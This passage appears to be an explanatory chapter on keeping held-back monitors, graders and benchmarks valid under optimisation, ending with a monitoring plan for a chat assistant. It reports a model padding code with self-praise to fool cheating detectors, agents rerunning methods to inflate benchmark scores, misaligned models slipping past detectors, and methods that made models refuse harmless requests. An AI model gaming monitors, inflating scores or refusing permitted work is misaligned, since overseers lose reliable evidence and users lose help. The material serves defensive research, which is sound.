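A held-back measure can lose validity even if nobody trains on it. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, a study from Aether Research, trained one model on programming tasks that rewarded cheating, and penalised answers that one detector scored as suspicious. Some detectors that were not used in training also became worse at telling cheating from honest work. In one run, the model learned to fill its answers with praise for its own code, which caused the weaker detectors to miss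 cheating and the stronger ones to give honest answers high suspicion scores too. In other cases, a detector gave cheating lower scores than before but still scored it above honest work, so a new threshold would have made the detector useful again. The study is too small to show how common these effects are. A team can check whether its own held-back measure still works by having people label some of the trained model's good and bad outputs, then comparing the measure's scores with those labels.

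Developers may also train on a held-back measure by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes such accidents with the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before answering. Developers read the CoT for signs of misbehaviour, and Redwood warns that such accidents can make later evaluations badly misleading.

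### Training on a test or only validating with it

Researchers disagree about whether developers should ever train on a test for misbehaviour. MacDermott argues in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* that they should use it only for validation. In MacDermott's hypothetical example, 10% of a developer's training methods produce an aligned model, one that behaves as its developer intends. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 models, 90 of the 100 aligned ones pass, and so do 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. If the developer discards each model that fails and tries another method at random, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

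If the developer instead penalises failures during training, MacDermott expects the chance to stay near 10%. The example assumes that a small adjustment can get a misaligned model past the test, and training will probably find that adjustment. The essay compares this to looking for a French speaker. Asking strangers to translate a sentence will probably find one, but a poster offering a million pounds for the translation will attract people who look it up.

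Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that developers should train a model only on its final output, and never on the technique they use to find out what it is doing.

The 50% figure depends on each new model being an independent draw, but real developers learn from failures. If they keep adjusting a method until a model passes, they are in effect slowly training on the test. Suppose their adjustments raise a misaligned model's chance of passing from 10% to 30%. A model that passes then has only a 25% chance of being aligned. Once misaligned models pass as often as aligned ones, that chance falls back to 10%.

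Repeated rejection is also a warning in itself. A reader of MacDermott's essay pointed out that training methods may succeed or fail together, because alignment may turn out to be easy or hard. Suppose the two cases are equally likely, and that 20% of methods work if it is easy and none if it is hard. The share of methods that work is still 10% on average, but each failure makes the hard case more likely:

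| Models that failed before the first pass | Chance that the passing model is aligned |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 34% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 3% |

A developer who has rejected 20 models should therefore suspect that the twenty-first passed by luck.

Another reader objected that training on a test could also make more models aligned. If it raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the developer would do better than by only rejecting models that fail, even if every model then passed, making the test useless. Neither side has general evidence on whether such training mostly removes bad behaviour or hides it.

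*When should we train against a scheming monitor* describes a further drawback. Suppose 50% of possible models are aligned, 40% are misaligned in ways that a test detects, and 10% are misaligned in ways that it misses. If training removes only the detectable group, the aligned share rises from 50% to 83%, but the undetected misaligned share also rises, from 10% to 17%. Discarding the models that fail the test has the same effect. This is an improvement if the developer would otherwise have released the detected models. If the developer would have investigated them instead, removing them makes an undetected failure more likely.

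### Stopping early

A team can also limit how hard it optimises, for instance by drawing fewer drafts or training for less time. Since the optimisation budget formula cannot give an exact stopping point, the team has to track a measure held back from optimisation.

While optimising prompts, Wahi had the software raise a warning whenever the pass rate rose on the visible test cases but not on the hidden ones. This check adds little work, but most of the hidden sets contained only four to eight cases, so a single case moved the pass rate by 12 to 25 percentage points. Sets that small can reveal a sharp fall in the pass rate, but they are too coarse to show that it has levelled off.

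Chen and colleagues looked for a plateau by taking methods from different places in the benchmark ranking and testing each in 100 simulated conversations. A lower score, on a scale from 1 to 10, means safer behaviour:

| Method's place in the benchmark ranking | Deception | Obeying instructions hidden in data |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
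| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Almost all of the improvement came in the lower half of the ranking. If this pattern holds generally, a team could stop well before the highest benchmark score and lose little. However, the researchers had only four methods for each kind of misbehaviour, so they could not tell a plateau from slow improvement.

Choosing a stopping point also introduces error. Suppose the running example's team compares ten equally good versions of its assistant, and each estimate has the ±3.1-point margin that prediction-powered inference gave earlier. By luck alone, the best-scoring version will look about 2.4 points better than it is, so the team should measure it again on fresh labels. Some agents in Chen and colleagues' study exploited such luck by rerunning the same method in the hope of a higher score. This accounted for 26 of the 39 confirmed cases of cheating,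 and no other kind of cheating reached the top three.

A team that checks more often detects a decline sooner. But each time it changes course because of a held-back result, it also optimises slightly for that measure. It can keep one more sample unused until the end, though this requires more labels.

### Fresh labels and recalibration

A grader can lose agreement with people just because the material it grades changes. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) call this judge drift, and in *PromptOps* they tested whether regular recalibration can reverse it. They used German and English conversations between shoppers and a chatbot, which people had marked from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, graded 500 turns in sequence. At six points, software revised the grader's instructions using the human marks up to then. After turn 214, the researchers abruptly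 changed the mix of high and low scores.

The table follows one method, which revised only the marking rubric, through streams in which low scores came first:

| Stage | Average error in points | Compared with the original instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the change | 0.37 | 58% lower |
| Just after the change | 0.66 | 12% higher |
| After the next revision | 0.69 | 11% lower |
| After the last revision | 0.52 | 25% lower |

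The stages contain different conversations, so the last column is the fairer comparison. Recalibration worked well until the change, when the revised rubric became worse than the one it had replaced. The revised rubric had probably adapted too closely to the earlier mix of scores, though Kleinkop and colleagues did not establish the cause. Later revisions recovered less than half of its lost advantage.

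The timing of revisions also affected the error. When the software revised the rubric as soon as the average error over 20 turns reached 0.4 points, the error over the whole stream was 0.47, compared with 0.53 on the fixed schedule. A slower trigger, with a window of 50 turns and a limit of 0.6 points, gave 0.56. This experiment supplied a human mark for every turn immediately, but a real team gets few marks, and gets them late, so it would react more slowly.

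A team that uses a set of labels to revise a grader needs different labels to test whether the revision worked. Wahi tuned a grader of code quality on 15 software directories until it matched the reference mark on 80% of them, but it matched only 51.9% on the full set of 54. Experts had marked only the original 15, and a model tuned to their marks had supplied the rest. Four rounds of changes to the grader's instructions brought no improvement. Agreement then rose from 42.6% to 51.9% when the grader wrote its reasons before its mark. This change was easy to try, though the gain was only five directories in a single run.

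### Exact checks and combined proxies

Where a computer can check part of the behaviour exactly, the result should override the grader's judgement. Wahi's system ran a few such checks on every proposed change to a prompt. It counted the edits, looked for instructions to read files, and confirmed that the output would keep its format. These checks took almost no compute, while the grader's review used about 10,000 tokens and a full rerun of the tests used tens of millions.

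Over about 50 rounds, the system stopped or reversed 13 changes. Six of them had passed the exact checks and the grader's review but lowered the pass rate in the rerun, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The grader had read the text of each change, which was weak evidence of how the agent would behave.

Exact checks catch only the faults their author foresaw. A canary, which is a test case that no honest system can pass, can help with this. Wahi discovered the idea by accident when one faulty case required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal breach of contract, and the agents that had found the stored answers passed it. A perfect score on a test with a canary therefore suggests that the answers have leaked, but an agent that deliberately failed the canary would go undetected.

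No program can determine whether praise is earned, but the team in the running example can still check one related behaviour exactly. They can ask the assistant a factual question twice, once neutrally and once with the user insisting on a wrong answer, and compare the answers. This would detect an assistant that gives in to users on facts, but not one that praises a weak business plan.

Combining several reward models or graders makes it harder to exploit the faults of any one of them. For example, a team might accept a reply only if all three of its reward models pass it. If each model wrongly passes 10% of flattering replies and their errors are independent, all three will pass only 0.1% of them. But if 4% of flattering replies have a feature that fools every model, about 4% will still get through, and optimisation will tend to produce more replies with that feature. Requiring all three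 models to agree also rejects more sound replies than using one model. If each wrongly fails 10% of sound replies, independently of the others, the three together reject 27%.

In related work, Chen and colleagues combined benchmark scores so that a method got zero overall if it failed to improve on even one benchmark. When they instead let the agents optimise for a single benchmark of hidden instructions, the best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. On two similar benchmarks, it closed the gap by 2.0% on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. Three teams that each worked on one benchmark of harmful requests also produced gains that barely carried over. A set of reward models trained on the same human comparisons would probably help less than these benchmarks did, because the models would share more of their errors.

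Pairing measures that fail in opposite directions also helps. On one benchmark of harmful requests, the methods that made a model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, while the acceptable methods closed 28.6%. Without a check on harmless requests, the agents would have chosen a model that refused far too much. A team that only penalises flattery may get an assistant that finds fault with everything, so it should also check that the assistant still praises good work.

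### Should research follow a metric?

These safeguards protect a proxy for one system's behaviour, but some researchers want a similar measure to guide a whole field. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) proposes one for alignment auditing, the search for hidden goals and bad behaviour in AI systems. Researchers would plant a problem in a test model and measure how often an automated auditor finds it with and without a new tool. Marks argues that without such a measure, newcomers don't know what to work on, nobody can tell which approaches are succeeding, and a few prominent people decide what counts as progress.

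Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied that great scientific advances create new concepts, which old metrics can't measure. He thinks bad metrics are worse than none, and wants junior researchers to try to understand misalignment rather than optimise a proxy someone else designed. Marks agrees about bad metrics but defends this one, and adds that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real.

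Other commenters doubted the test models more than the idea of measurement. Fabien Roger expects most auditing methods to find a given planted problem either almost always or almost never, so the hard part is building good test models. Ryan Greenblatt's main worry is that the planted problems will differ too much from the most dangerous real ones. Marks acknowledges a similar risk and suggests also using released models with known faults, such as the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Good test models also take a lot of work to build. The first took his team 8 to 12 months of full-time work, though he thinks a similar one would now take 1.5 to 3 months.

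Chen and colleagues' results support Marks for failures that are already well understood, since the agents raised several scores and the improvement mostly carried over to a held-out test. The results do not answer Ngo's objection, because every failure in the study already had benchmarks. By contrast, none of OpenAI's release tests tracked sycophancy when it approved the faulty GPT-4o update.

### A monitoring plan for the running example

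Suppose the team uses its grader to choose among changes to the assistant and releases a new version each week. It could monitor the grader as follows, with thresholds fixed in advance:

| Check | How often | Cost | Result that suspends the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions asked with and without pressure from the user, plus one canary | Every change | Almost none | The assistant passes the canary |
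| Grader's verdicts on 10,000 random replies, and panel labels for 100 that it passed and 50 that it failed | Weekly | $1,400 | The panel finds 8 or more of the 100 passed replies unsound |
| Share of sound replies, estimated from the last four weeks of labels | Every four weeks | None extra | The grader's pass rate has risen by 4 points or more, but the estimated share has not risen |
| New experts label 100 replies that the panel has already judged | Every three months | $800 | The new experts reverse more than 15 verdicts |

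If the assistant gives in to pressure on the factual questions after a change, the team rejects the change, whatever the grader's score. The panel does not know the grader's verdicts. The developers see only totals, so they cannot tune the assistant to individual labels.

The weekly sample contains more passed replies because optimisation will favour replies that the grader wrongly passes. At the start, 2.9% of passed replies are unsound, so the panel should find about three in 100. At that rate, it would find eight or more, enough to trigger a suspension, by chance about once in two years. If the share of unsound replies rose to 10%, each weekly sample would have a 79% chance of triggering a suspension. If it rose to 6%, the chance would be 25% in any one week and 69% over four weeks.

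For the four-weekly estimate, the team weights the passed and failed groups by their share of all replies, which gives a margin of about ±2.3 points. If the grader's accuracy had not changed, a 4-point rise in its pass rate would mean a real improvement of about 4.7 points. If the estimate has not risen, that is therefore good evidence that the assistant has learned to pass the grader's checks without giving better replies.

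The plan costs about $76,000 a year, slightly less than having the panel read 10,000 replies once. It would almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000 replies, and the new experts may share the panel's blind spots. The team would still need random audits with A/B tests to learn whether the accepted changes help users.

During a suspension, the team stops choosing changes by the grader's score. The team can still use the grader to estimate the share of sound replies, because fresh panel labels correct for the grader's new errors. To resume full use of the grader, the team buys 300 labels on the current version's replies for $2,400, revises the grader with half of them, and tests the revision on the other half. If the new experts triggered the suspension, the team first has to settle what "sound" means. Otherwise it would be fitting the grader to labels it no longer trusts.
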